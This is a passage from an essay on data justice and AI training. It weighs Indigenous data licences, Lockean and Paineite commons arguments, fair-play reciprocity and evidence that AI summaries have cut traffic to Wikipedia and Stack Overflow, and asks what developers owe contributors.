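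The practical terms are stricter than that general language suggests. Kukutai reports that anyone who wants to connect software to Te Hiku's language tools must first sign a legally binding agreement that forbids using them for surveillance or tracking, for mining Māori data, or for building collections of Māori text or speech. A developer therefore can't legally use the service to produce training data for a competing model. Te Hiku can impose these terms because it can refuse to provide the service, much as a country can refuse to hand over a plant. The agreement doesn't protect recordings that are already on the open web, and Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty to fill the gap.

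Te Hiku has accepted similar limits on its own work. A release from New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2024), lists conditions for Te Hiku's use of recordings that had already been broadcast. Te Hiku may not make money from access to them, and may not rebroadcast or reuse them except as agreed. An AI developer that found the same recordings online might well have called them publicly available.

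### A licence that charges by country

African researchers have tried to write such conditions into a standard licence. The legal scholars Okorie and Omino designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence to address a problem with ordinary open licences, which give everyone the same permission. A start-up in Nigeria and a large technology company can both download a free collection of African speech, but only the large company has the computers and staff to turn it into a product quickly. It may then sell that product to the people whose voices were recorded.

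Okorie and Omino (2025) support unequal terms by citing a South African case about blind readers. The constitutional court held that copyright law couldn't treat blind readers like everyone else, because having to get permission for accessible copies was a much greater burden for them. The case supports the general idea that identical rules can be unfair, but it isn't a close precedent because the licence adds an obstacle for an advantaged group rather than removing one for a disadvantaged group.

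Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, explains that the licence requires all users to give credit and share any adapted dataset on the same terms. Users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must also provide a benefit before they use the data. The dataset's provider chooses the benefit, such as money, access to computers, or a role in developing the product. A Ghanaian university could therefore start using a set of recordings at once, while a Californian company would first have to contact the provider and agree to its terms.

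So far, the licence covers one dataset, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about five million people in Kenya speak. People who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. The Mozilla Foundation, which supported the licence's development, commissioned Tarkowski's report, so the report's criticisms are probably not hostile. Tarkowski finds the benefit-sharing terms underdeveloped and doubts that communities could enforce them. Tarkowski also points out that Chinese companies owe no benefit, because China isn't classed as high-income. Another African licence, Esethu, avoids this by distinguishing only between Africa and everywhere else.

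Okorie and Omino admit that someone who publishes a dataset may be unable to find out who has broken its licence, and they want governments to set a standard for AI developers. A licence also does little where copyright law already allows developers to copy public material for training, because they do not need permission. A provider that wants firmer control can require a signed contract before giving access, as Te Hiku does, but the data are then no longer open in the usual sense.

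### Who can speak for a language?

The choice that people in the Dholuo workshops made about their own recordings also affects millions of speakers who weren't there. Some of those speakers might rather have a good voice assistant soon than a fairer licence. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* reports that Omino, at a meeting on African language data, distinguished language communities, which keep a language alive, from data communities, which make datasets. The two can want different things, so a developer with the consent of one doesn't necessarily have the consent of the other.

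This objection is strongest against anyone who claims to control a whole language, and weaker against a community that sets terms for recordings it made and looked after, as Te Hiku does. A library can set rules for its own archive without representing every reader. There are also ways to avoid choosing one people when several share the same knowledge. For example, a protocol of the African Regional Intellectual Property Organization, which Morgera describes, provides for registering all the communities concerned and settling disputes between them.

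Communities can also control their knowledge too tightly. Te Hiku itself warns that they sometimes withhold knowledge to protect it from outsiders and end up keeping it from their own people, so that it is no longer passed on. The risk is serious for a language with few speakers, since its survival depends on people using it.

Small communities face a different problem when they ask for a share of the benefits. IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice's *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025) proposes giving communities whose data "significantly contributed" to a model free or preferential access and a fair share of the revenue. Suppose one word in 100,000 of a model's training text is Māori. By volume, Māori speakers have contributed almost nothing, but without their text the model would be of little use in Māori. A fair test of contribution would have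 to consider what the model can do in the language as well as the number of words.

Some knowledge has spread too far for any of these methods to work. Many peoples have used willow bark against pain, thousands of texts mention it, and no single community could reasonably ask a developer for permission or payment. Dutfield made an exception for knowledge that people can still attribute to one group, using hoodia as his example, and this exception seems right for training data too. It covers the Passamaquoddy recordings because their source is known. Conditions for their use are also attached, so a developer could easily ask the community before training on them, or leave them out.

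## Does a common inheritance of knowledge give everyone a claim?

Nobody knows who first learned that willow bark eases pain, and the same is true of arithmetic, grammar and most of what a language model learns from its training text. Several philosophers and economists have argued that such knowledge belongs to everyone because no one in particular made it, and that anyone who grows rich by using it owes everyone a share. This argument was originally about land. If it is right, people whom treaties and licences leave out also have a claim, including those who have never written anything online.

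### Locke on mixing labour

John Locke wanted to explain how anyone could own part of a world that God had given to mankind in common. His argument in the *Second Treatise* (1689) starts from the premise that each person owns her own body, and therefore her labour. When she gathers acorns in a wood, she joins her labour to them. Nobody else has a right to that labour, so nobody else has a right to the acorns, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". Locke says she doesn't need the consent of all mankind, because she would starve waiting for it.

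Philosophers call the condition that people leave enough for others the Lockean *proviso*. Locke illustrates it with a man who takes a long drink from a river. He injures nobody, because everyone else still has the whole river to drink from.

An AI developer could say much the same about the web, since it gathered text open to everyone, put a great deal of work into it, and left the text where it was. But articles, unlike acorns, are made by someone's labor, so by Locke's own rule the writer already owns what she wrote. Locke also says that a man who still has plenty of good land available has no right to "the benefit of another's Pains". That counts against a developer that takes a novelist's work without permission, and equally against a member of the public who wants part of what the developer's engineers built.

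The philosopher Kreuder (2023), in *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?*, uses Locke to support the writers' claim. He argues that the people whose work went into the training data mixed their labour into whatever the model produces, so they own part of it along with the developer. He considers the objection that teachers would then own part of their students' essays, and replies that a model's output, unlike a student's, is wholly determined by its input. But Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, point out that this isn't quite true, because an image generator can produce dramatically different pictures from the same request, depending on a random starting number. Kreuder's reply also makes the writers' claim depend on models being uncreative, so the claim would weaken as models improved.

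The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick raised an older problem with mixing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just loses the juice. A person whose forty restaurant reviews were among the trillions of words used to train a model is in much the same position.

Locke's text offers stronger support for a claim by Wikipedia's editors. He distinguishes the wild common of the first ages from the English village common, which existed by agreement among the villagers. Nobody could enclose any part of the village common without the consent of all the other commoners. Wikipedia and free software resemble it, since their licences set out what people may do with the material. But Locke adds that such land is the joint property of "this Countrey, or this Parish" and not of all mankind, so his argument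 doesn't support a claim by everyone else.

### Paine's ground-rent

Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American and French revolutions, accepted that farmers should own what they add to the land. He denied that this gave them the land itself. Paine's *Agrarian Justice*, which he wrote in the winter of 1795–96, argues as follows:

1. Nobody made the earth, so in its uncultivated state it was the common property of the human race.
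2. A person who cultivates land is entitled to the value of the improvement and no more.
3. Nobody can separate the improvement from the soil, so whoever keeps one keeps both.
4. Every landowner therefore owes the community a "ground-rent" for the soil.

Paine wanted to collect the rent when property passed to heirs. He took a government estimate of £1,300 million for England's total wealth and assumed that a thirtieth of it, about £43 million, changed hands through death each year. The state would take a tenth of each inheritance, plus another tenth on average when the heirs were not the dead person's children. That would raise about £5.7 million a year, enough to pay everyone £15 at twenty-one and £10 a year from fifty. Rich and poor alike would get the money, because he saw it as compensation for a lost inheritance, not charity.

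Applied to AI, the shared record would be the soil and the model the improvement, so a developer would keep the value it added and pay rent on the rest. Paine's version has the advantage of accusing nobody of theft, since he blamed the system of landed property and not the current owners. But his first premise is false of the record, because people made it. Paine distinguished natural property from property that people invent or acquire, and thought equal shares in the second kind were impossible because people never contribute to it equally. He also meant the payments to compensate people for losing land they could have farmed, and training a model on books doesn't stop anyone from reading them.

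A second argument, near the end of Paine's pamphlet, applies better to knowledge. Paine writes that a man alone on an island, or even a continent, can't become rich. Whatever a person accumulates beyond what his own hands produce comes from living in society, he argues, so the person owes part of it back. This argument doesn't assume that people once held something in common or that anyone has lost it. It also covers every kind of wealth, which is why Paine applied his tax to personal property as well as land.

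### How one tenth became nine tenths

L. T. Hobhouse, a British liberal, developed Paine's second argument in *Economic Liberalism*, a chapter of his book *Liberalism* (1911). He writes that a businessman who thinks he made his fortune alone forgets the police who protect it, the skilled workers he hires, and the inventions that generations of scientists built up. Hobhouse argues that wealth has a social source as well as a personal one, and that individuals are entitled only to the part that comes from them. He concludes that a tax on the social part takes nothing that rightfully belongs to the taxpayer. "Peter is not robbed", he writes, because without the tax Peter would be robbing the state.

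The two parts are easy to separate for a building plot in London, whose value comes from the city around it and not from the landlord. Hobhouse admits that they are much harder to separate in industry, so he proposes that a person should get whatever reward she needs to do her best work and to stay able to do it. Anything above that is surplus, which belongs to the community. A government can look for the surplus by taxing an activity and seeing whether people do less of it. Suppose a company would have built its model for a profit of $2 billion, but it makes $5 billion. On Hobhouse's view, the other $3 billion belongs to society, whether or not anyone can trace it to particular books.

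In 2000 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that "social capital" could hardly account for less than about 90% of income in places like the United States. By social capital he meant mainly stored knowledge, including the skills of organisation and government. He reached this figure by comparing incomes in the poorest and richest countries, and he thought laziness could explain little of the gap. In principle, the estimate would justify a flat income tax of 90%, but Simon suggested 70%, which would pay for all existing government programmes and leave about $8,000 a year for every inhabitant. Someone earning $100,000 would keep $30,000, three times the $10,000 that Simon thought she had really earned.

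Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly made the fullest case in *Unjust Deserts* (2008), which can be reduced to four steps:

1. Most of what people now produce depends on knowledge that earlier generations built up.
2. No living person created that knowledge, so nobody deserves its fruits more than anyone else.
3. People should share equally, or at least more equally, what nobody deserves more than others.
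4. The wealth that comes from inherited knowledge should therefore be shared much more equally than it is.

Their evidence for the first step comes from economists. *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an excerpt from the book, cites Robert Solow's finding that technical change explained nearly 90% of American productivity growth between 1909 and 1949. William Baumol attributed a similar share of present output to innovation since 1870. In Lardner's interview with them, also called *Unjust Deserts*, Daly asks how far Bill Gates would have got if he had needed to work out for himself everything he knew when he started Microsoft. Daly says Gates deserves only as much as he would have achieved that way.

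Locke had instead used similar fractions to support the owner's claim. He estimated that labour accounts for nine tenths of the value of useful products, or more likely ninety-nine hundredths. But he also observed that a loaf of bread contains the work of those who cut the timber for the plough and dug the iron, and he never asked what the farmer owed them. Alperovitz and Daly credit nearly all of that earlier work, and the knowledge behind it, to society.

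These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Solow's figure is what remained of growth after he subtracted the effect of more capital per worker, so it includes anything he didn't measure. It is also a share of growth over forty years, during which many of the people improving the technology were alive and being paid for it. Daly's test for Gates doesn't show how to divide the credit. A cake needs both an inherited recipe and a cook, so by that test each deserves all of it.

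Simon's 90% estimate is even harder to apply to AI. Anyone in a poor country with a library or an internet connection can read much of the same science as an engineer in California, so published knowledge can't explain most of the gap between their incomes. Courts, firms, experienced colleagues and family connections explain more of it. Simon counted some of these too, but none of them is in the shared record. His estimate may be a fair guess at how much people owe to living in a rich society, but it doesn't measure what a developer owes for using text.

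### Furendal's case for a digital commons

The political theorist Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, applies this tradition to training data. He starts with people whose claims don't depend on it. Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist, had put many fantasy pictures online with detailed descriptions, which made them unusually good training material. By 2022 users had noticed that image generators often imitated his style. In Khosrowi and colleagues' terms, his contribution was relevant and hard to replace, because some of the output would look different without his pictures. Furendal thinks a licensing scheme could pay artists like Rutkowski. It would make AI companies less profitable but wouldn't require a change in who owns them.

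Licensing fails for the by-products of life online, such as posts, clicks and old forum answers. One person's data are worth almost nothing until they are combined with other people's, and Furendal cites a finding that most users of services that sell personal data on their behalf can earn only $5 to $15 a month. The contracts are also poor. Stack Overflow, where people had answered programming questions since 2008, sold AI developers access to those answers. When users complained, the company pointed them to its terms of service, which many had accepted before anyone thought of forum posts as training data.

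Furendal therefore proposes treating the data as a "digital commons" that each generation inherits and adds to. On this view, companies have enclosed the commons as landowners once enclosed fields, and they owe compensation, as Paine argued landowners did. People are owed this compensation because they co-own the commons, so a farmer who has never been online has as good a claim as Rutkowski. This is no longer strictly a contribution claim, because the farmer did nothing to help make the model.

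Whether a common inheritance of knowledge gives everyone a claim depends largely on what "commons" means. Locke's acorns were common in the sense that anyone could take them and owe nothing, whereas Paine thought the earth was joint property whose users owed rent to the other owners. The public domain works like Locke's acorns, since anyone may reprint Austen without paying. Furendal's argument needs it to be joint property like Paine's earth, but the fact that many generations built it up doesn't prove that it is. He concedes that the argument shows only that companies should compensate the public. A basic income or a grant to every young adult would do that while leaving the companies in private hands.

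### The public library

Crowcroft and colleagues argue for a civil right to AI, which would share access instead of money. They base their case on the public library, which lets people read whatever their income. They argue that because models learned from knowledge the public produced, restricting the models' output would "privatize the benefits of publicly created knowledge". They class AI as "social infrastructure", meaning systems that must be provided fairly because they support basic social functions and rely on collective resources.

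In *We Are All Creators*, Linares-Pellicer, Izquierdo-Domenech and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They deny that training is theft, and they think people can't be paid individually because nobody could trace the billions of contributions behind a single sentence or pixel. But they describe models as crystallised collective knowledge, and therefore argue that models should be widely accessible so that nobody is shut out.

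Both arguments move too quickly from what a product is made of to who may use it. A publisher can charge for a map even if it shows only public streets. The existence of libraries doesn't show that publishers owe the public free books, because libraries buy the books they lend, usually with tax money. The exact parallel would be a government buying AI subscriptions for everyone who couldn't afford one, with taxpayers paying the developers.

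The library example does help explain why anyone would want access when money is more flexible. Towns built libraries instead of handing out book vouchers partly because one copy can serve hundreds of readers, and because people who can read and learn are better able to take part in public life. Crowcroft and colleagues make the point about public life for AI, which they expect people to need for school, job applications and dealing with public offices.

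The first point is less true of AI. Each answer takes computing power and electricity, so unlimited free use would be very expensive. Crowcroft and colleagues accept this and would ration use, for example with a "max-min" rule, which raises the allowance of whoever has least before anyone else gets more. They also note that models work worse in minority languages. Speakers of those languages would have the same right as English speakers but get less from it.

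### If nobody has lost anything

Locke's proviso is hard to use against an AI developer. Copying uses nothing up, so training seems to leave "enough, and as good" for others more completely than any farmer could. In an analogy Furendal offers critics, AI companies are like firms that build hydroelectric plants on a stream. They own the electricity, but the water flows on to whoever wants to build another plant. Locke also thought that enclosing land benefits other people, because a man who can live off ten cultivated acres instead of a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. AI might similarly benefit others, for example by giving people free medical advice.

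Nozick's version of the proviso requires less than Locke's seems to. An owner may leave others with less to take, as long as they are no worse off than if the resource had stayed open to everyone. In an example close to AI, Nozick describes a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can buy, and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Nozick thinks the researcher wrongs nobody, because others can still get the chemicals. By the same reasoning, a developer could charge whatever it liked for its model, or keep it to itself.

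The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick's baseline is too low. Nozick compares private ownership only with a world in which nobody owns the thing, and ignores the possibility that people might have owned it jointly and done better. If a model creates $100 of value and the public gets $1 of it, the public is better off than with no model, so Nozick's condition is met. Cohen's objection shows that being no worse off isn't enough to make a division fair, but it doesn't establish the premise Furendal needs, that people owned the record jointly in the first place.

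Furendal's own reply is that the companies harvested the web at a uniquely good moment, when it was full of human writing and cheap to collect. He argues that latecomers will find worse material, because AI-generated pages are filling the web and there will be fewer journalists to write good articles if chatbots take away newspapers' income. Nozick's theory can accommodate this argument, since he held that if every waterhole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge what he likes. But Furendal wrote in 2024, when he could cite reports that the supply of good text was nearly exhausted. Since then, models have come to depend less on new text to improve, and open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Better evidence for his argument is that sites such as Stack Overflow now charge for data that early developers took for free. That gives later developers a complaint,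 but it doesn't give one to most of the public, who were never going to train a model.

The strongest reply to the "nothing is lost" objection is that models compete with the people whose work they were trained on. Linares-Pellicer and colleagues report that this is a central argument of copyright holders. A translator still has her translations after a company trains on them, but she may lose her customers. If she loses half her income, free use of a chatbot won't make up for it, and she is worse off than if nobody had trained the model.

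Nozick expected a complaint like this and excluded it. His proviso doesn't forbid someone from gathering materials, making what another person sells and taking her customers. This is reasonable for bakers, since a new bakery doesn't need the old one's bread. But the developer did need translations, and used the translators' own work to replace them. The complaint has to be collective, because if the company had left out one translator's work, the model would have been just as good and she would have lost just as many customers. The use of the whole profession's work harmed her. So this reply supports a claim by translators, illustrators and journalists as groups, but not by people whose work the model doesn't replace, such as a dentist who once posted holiday photographs.

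### Inheriting from the dead

Most of the people who built up human knowledge are dead, and it isn't obvious who inherits their claim. Authors leave their copyrights to named heirs, not to humanity, and once a copyright expires, AI companies are as free to use the work as the public is.

Van Parijs, the philosopher whose basic income proposal Simon was discussing, avoids the difficulty by dropping the idea that a claim passes down from the dead. He credits Paine with the thought that people can be entitled to something "simply by virtue of one's membership in the relevant community", rather than because they contributed or are in need. In his view, earlier generations left a gift that nobody living earned. Some people happen to be well placed to profit from it, and a tax on their income is a fee for using that good fortune.

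This is a better answer than trying to trace an inheritance, but if no living person deserves the gift, the public doesn't deserve it either. The case for equal shares then has to come from a general principle about luck, like the one Alperovitz and Daly rely on in their third step. Someone who thinks unearned advantages belong to whoever makes good use of them will reject that principle, and no fact about the history of knowledge will change her mind. A further difficulty is that the principle would cover nearly all income. Everyone may already use knowledge such as Euclid's geometry, and sharing it takes nothing from anyone, so the principle has to apply to the income people earn by using it.

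Later generations are heirs too. If the living hold the record in trust, they have a duty to hand it on in good condition. That would mean keeping archives open and paying people to keep producing reliable writing. A single payment to everyone now alive would not meet that duty.

### A debt of AI companies, or of everyone?

A barber uses inherited knowledge, from the steel in her scissors to the arithmetic in her accounts. So do drug companies and the writers whose books trained the models. Hobhouse, Simon and Van Parijs would all accept this, because they were defending taxes on income or wealth in general rather than on a particular industry. Alperovitz and Daly also proposed a general tax, a yearly 2% on the wealth of the richest 5% of American households, to pay for education grants.

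AI companies depend on the record more directly than a barber who has learned from other people, because they copy people's actual words by the trillion. This difference matters for copyright, and perhaps for whether the companies have treated writers fairly. It matters little to the inheritance argument, which is about how much of someone's income comes from knowledge she didn't create, however she acquired it. If AI companies gain more from the inheritance than barbers do, they will have higher profits, and an ordinary tax on profits will already collect more from them.

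A special levy could also miss Hobhouse's surplus. Furendal notes that scarce chips help make AI expensive to develop, and speculates that the most sought-after engineers may be paid more than it takes to keep them working. The surplus may then go to a chip manufacturer or a few engineers while the developer makes a loss. A general tax can reach whoever receives it.

Existing taxes may still fail to reach enough of it. Many governments depend heavily on taxing wages, and neither a machine nor the worker it replaces pays income tax. Furendal takes this problem seriously, and it is a good reason to tax capital more as automation spreads. But the reason would be just as good if the machines had not been trained on human knowledge. He also suggests describing displaced workers as part-owners who collect a dividend, since people resent taxes less when they see the money as already belonging to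 someone else. That description may be politically effective, but it isn't evidence that the workers were part-owners.

Furendal thinks AI companies stand out because of their power. In his view, the case for collective ownership is most compelling if private AI companies could grow strong enough to threaten democratic institutions. They can lobby against rules they dislike and make some policies so costly that politicians never propose them. A basic income would not reduce that influence. Regulation might also fail, because companies that strong could weaken it. Public ownership of shares, or seats on the board, would give elected representatives a say in the companies' decisions. This argument is stronger than the one from data because it explains why ownership has to change and why AI differs from barbering, but it doesn't depend on the shared record.

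The inheritance argument is also hard to apply across borders. Hobhouse remarked that a plot of land in London owes its value partly to London, partly to the British Empire and partly to Western civilisation, yet he assigned all of that value to the British state. The heirs of the shared record live everywhere, but only a few governments can tax the companies that profit most from it. Furendal observes that nationalising these companies might empower Americans but would leave most of the world with no more say than before. Simon set aside justice between countries, but he noted that rich countries can share knowledge abroad at lower cost than goods. Heirs who will never receive American tax revenue may find it easier to get the use of a model than money.

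## Do fairness and reciprocity require developers to give back?

A claim based on inheritance applies to barbers as well as AI companies, since both profit from knowledge they did not create. Arguments from fairness are narrower because they concern the people who still write and check the articles, code and papers that developers use. If these arguments succeed, developers owe something to the people who maintain a shared project, but not necessarily to everyone.

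### The principle of fair play

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a duty that John Rawls later called *fair play*. When people run a joint enterprise under rules that limit their freedom, those who have kept the rules have a right to expect the same from anyone who benefits. Suppose twenty households share a well and take turns cleaning it, while another household draws water every day but never helps. Nobody goes short of water, but that household still treats the others unfairly by leaving all the work to them.

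Fair play therefore avoids the objection that copying a text takes nothing from anyone, but it also limits what is owed. The newcomer must take a turn at cleaning the well but need not share what it earns by selling lemonade made with the water. Similarly, the principle might require an AI developer to help maintain Wikipedia without giving the public any claim on the developer's profits.

Nozick objected that the principle of fairness would let people impose duties on others without asking them. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and post a list that assigns each adult a day to run it. For 138 days they play records, read the news and tell stories, and you sometimes enjoy listening. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up your day when your turn comes, since you never agreed to the scheme and might have preferred to do without it.

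Rawls's version of the principle largely avoids this objection, because it applies only to people who have accepted the benefits voluntarily. The philosopher A. John Simmons later distinguished accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. A person accepts a benefit by trying to get it, or by taking it willingly and knowingly. You can't help hearing a loudspeaker in your own street, but AI developers write software to collect web pages, select the parts they want and build a product from them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly reply to Nozick that developers do not use public knowledge passively.

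### Which contributors have a shared project?

Fair play also requires a joint enterprise with rules. Williams uses the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's term "commons-based peer production" for projects in which people choose their own tasks and add the results to a common stock. Someone has to check the contributions, so Wikipedia has editors, open-source software has maintainers who accept or reject changes, and science has peer review. Benkler considered science the most important example.

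Most people who use these projects give nothing back. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) notes that millions of people use open-source software but only a small fraction contribute code, documentation or bug reports. A student who reads Wikipedia every day and never edits it breaks no rule, because the editors invite everyone to read it for free. AI developers could argue that they are doing the same thing as the student, only on a much larger scale.

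That defence fails when the developer does something the rules restrict. A programmer who distributes an improved version of a program under the GNU General Public License gives up the chance to keep her version closed, and she can reasonably expect others who build on the code to do the same. A company that trains a closed coding assistant on such code benefits from her restraint but keeps its own product closed. Even if a court decided that the model is not a derivative work and that the licence doesn't apply, the company would still be acting against the plain purpose of the arrangement, which is to keep shared code and whatever people build from it shared. Programmers who chose a licence that allows closed products don't have this complaint.

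Scientists have a weaker case. They expect each other to publish and give credit, but companies have always read journals and kept their own results secret, and few people think this is unfair. People who post on the web at large have no case under this principle. When they review restaurants or caption their holiday photographs, they aren't limiting their freedom for one another's sake, so a developer that uses their words isn't refusing to do its part in a shared effort.

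On forums such as Stack Overflow, users correct each other's answers, and many answer questions because strangers once answered theirs. Paying a forum's owner for a licence doesn't settle what a developer owes these users. Before going public in 2024, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million, but the volunteers who had written the posts got none of the money.

### The charge of exploitation

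Williams makes the broader accusation that the AI industry exploits the commons. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, and this can happen even when they benefit. A tow-truck driver who charges a stranded motorist ten times the normal price exploits her, although she is better off than if he had never come. So developers can't answer the accusation just by showing that contributors benefit from chatbots.

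Williams supports the charge by comparing the trillions of dollars the companies hope to earn with what they return to the people who built the commons. He puts that return in the low billions, most of it from a $1.5 billion settlement between the AI company Anthropic and book authors. The comparison is rough because it sets hoped-for revenue against money already promised, and much of the revenue would go to chips, electricity and staff. On the other hand, the settlement was about pirated copies of books, not training as such, so it overstates what contributors have received for training.

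A large gap between the two sums does not prove unfairness. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) calls it a fallacy to move from "this has value" to "someone has a property right in it". A street musician who earns money from the crowds a nearby theatre attracts owes the theatre nothing for that benefit. To show exploitation, Williams must show that something was wrong with the terms on which developers took the material, as well as that they profited from it.

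Developers' own terms of service provide better evidence about reciprocity. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on AI personhood, quotes Rawls's criterion of reciprocity. It requires people who propose terms of cooperation to think it reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, and not because they are in a weaker position. Developers propose that anyone may learn from text they can lawfully read. Yet *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) finds that several developers forbid customers to use a model's output to compete with them, while disclaiming ownership of that output. The paper also argues that the companies probably have no intellectual property in it.

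A developer that wants customers to respect its ban on copying its model's answers has little ground for ignoring novelists who print a ban on AI training in their books. *Don't train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent books contain such statements, which probably have no legal force. The developer could reply that its customers agreed to the restriction, and that copying a finished model's answers lets others skip the research behind it. But a novel is a finished product too, and novelists' bans get much less respect than developers' bans do.

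### Has AI damaged the commons?

Under the principle of fair play, developers should share the work of maintaining the sources they use. If they are also making that work harder, they have a second, simpler duty to repair or prevent the damage. Using a text doesn't deplete it, but volunteers' time and server capacity can run out. In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth (2023) warned that people might ask models for information and stop visiting the sites the models had learned from, leaving fewer visitors to become contributors. This is called the "paradox of reuse", because a site can lose its community when its content is useful elsewhere.

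The clearest measurement concerns Google's AI Overviews, which answer a search query above the list of links. Google made them a standard feature in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions. Monthly visits from search engines to the average English article fell 15.7%, from 4,222 to 3,559. Visits to the German versions fell 10.8%, so something else was also reducing traffic. Relative to the German versions, the English articles lost about 5.5% of their visits (84.3% ÷ 89.2% = 94.5%), which can be attributed to AI Overviews. The comparison with French gave 4.8%. Altogether, English Wikipedia lost roughly 100 million visits a month.

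Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on readers who saw the summaries was probably larger. According to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026), Google disputes the study's measure of referrals and maintains that the summaries send people to useful pages. That may be true of some sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found commenting on Reddit rose after the summaries appeared, perhaps because the summaries link to Reddit so often.

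Total figures show a larger decline but are weaker evidence of its cause. According to the Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. The foundation blames AI, though people also change their habits for other reasons. Pew adds that crawlers, AI bots and other software made more than 88 billion page views in 2025. Wikipedia has to pay for the servers that handle this traffic, but gets no donations from the software. Not all of the traffic comes from AI developers, since search engines have sent crawlers for decades.

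Wikipedia has clearly lost visits, and the Wikimedia Foundation fears that it will lose volunteers and donors as a result, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. But *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) summarises studies that found only muted effects on editing, so the loss of contributors is still mostly a prediction.

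Stack Overflow has lost contributions as well. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, its activity had fallen by 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT wasn't officially available, according to *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025). A programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot loses nothing by not posting the question, but other programmers can't find the answer in a private conversation. *Good Question!* (2026) adds that programming communities on Reddit, which have stronger social ties, had no comparable drop. It also reports that photographers on the photo-sharing site Unsplash uploaded less and left at higher rates after their photographs went into an AI training dataset. Unlike the programmers, they hadn't had questions answered by a chatbot, so they seem to have objected to how others used their work.

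Williams reports that the volunteers who check contributions now face a flood of poor submissions made with AI tools, which he calls "slop spam". Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with language models, and maintainers of open-source projects face large numbers of worthless proposed changes and security reports. The people who submit this material are most directly to blame. Developers share some responsibility because they profit from the tools and could help pay for the extra checking or make machine-written text easier to detect.

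Huang and Siddarth wanted companies to disclose what they train on, pay into a consortium for independent monitoring, and contribute high-quality data to the commons. They also proposed shared ownership for people who supply data used to refine a model. Contributing data comes closest to fair play, because companies would be doing the same kind of work as everyone else in the project.

Developers have a selfish reason to do some of this, since they have trained on these sites and may want to again. But each would rather leave the cost to its competitors, because a well-kept Wikipedia is equally useful to those that paid nothing. The selfish reason also weakens as models need less new text. The duty to avoid damage remains even then because, as *Good Question!* points out, falling participation makes these sites worse for human readers.

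### Value that models return

Developers can reply that they already give a great deal back. Many people use chatbots for free, and Williams acknowledges that AI has produced a "staggering array" of new mathematical results, which anyone can build on once they are published. He considers a comparison with fertiliser companies, which make farmers more productive and charge for it. He answers that scholars mostly don't work for profit, whereas AI companies are trying to amass fortunes. This answer is weak, because a product can be just as useful to the buyer when the seller is greedy.

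*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, offers a more hopeful view of the commons. In the paper's economic model, AI takes over the contributions it can imitate, which gives people more reason to supply the ones it can't, which take more effort. The overall quality of what people and AI produce together rises as a result. That could happen on a site where experts are glad to leave routine questions to a machine. The result is theoretical, however, and the photographers on Unsplash responded to AI by contributing less.

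Whether a return satisfies reciprocity depends on who gets it and whether it is what they need. Wikipedia's editors, like everyone else, find free chatbots useful, but the encyclopedia needs money for servers, people to check articles, and readers who might become editors. A chatbot that summarises an article without sending anyone to it supplies none of these. Claessens (2026), in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*, similarly notes that AI draws heavily on Wikipedia without always sending back readers, contributors or revenue. A published proof is a better return to mathematicians, who can use it as they use their colleagues' work. Releasing a model's weights would be a comparable return to programmers who share code, if the release were safe.

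### People learn without paying

Writers learn from other writers, and rarely pay more than the price of a book to do so. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) argues that anyone with lawful access to information should be free to read, analyse and build on it, including with AI. His article comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, but the merit of the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Anyone who thinks developers should pay has to explain how training differs from reading.

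The most obvious difference between human reading and AI training is scale. *Unsettled Law* (2024) estimates that few people would copy more than a few thousand books if they copied everything they read in a lifetime, whereas one well-known training set contained nearly 200,000. Scale matters because it helps a company sell passable imitations of many kinds of writing to millions of customers at once. If a woman with a perfect memory read 200,000 library books, nobody would expect her to pay for the reading alone.

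At least one court has distinguished AI training from human learning because of the competition it could create. In June 2025, one American judge compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later another, Vince Chhabria, rejected the analogy, as *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) recounts. He reasoned that a flood of machine-made works could dilute the market for human ones and remove the incentive to create them. He still ruled for the developer, Meta, because the authors who sued had not produced enough evidence of such harm. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* takes the opposite view, that new works that copy nobody's expression cause no legal harm merely by belonging to the same genre, just as human romance novelists may compete with one another.

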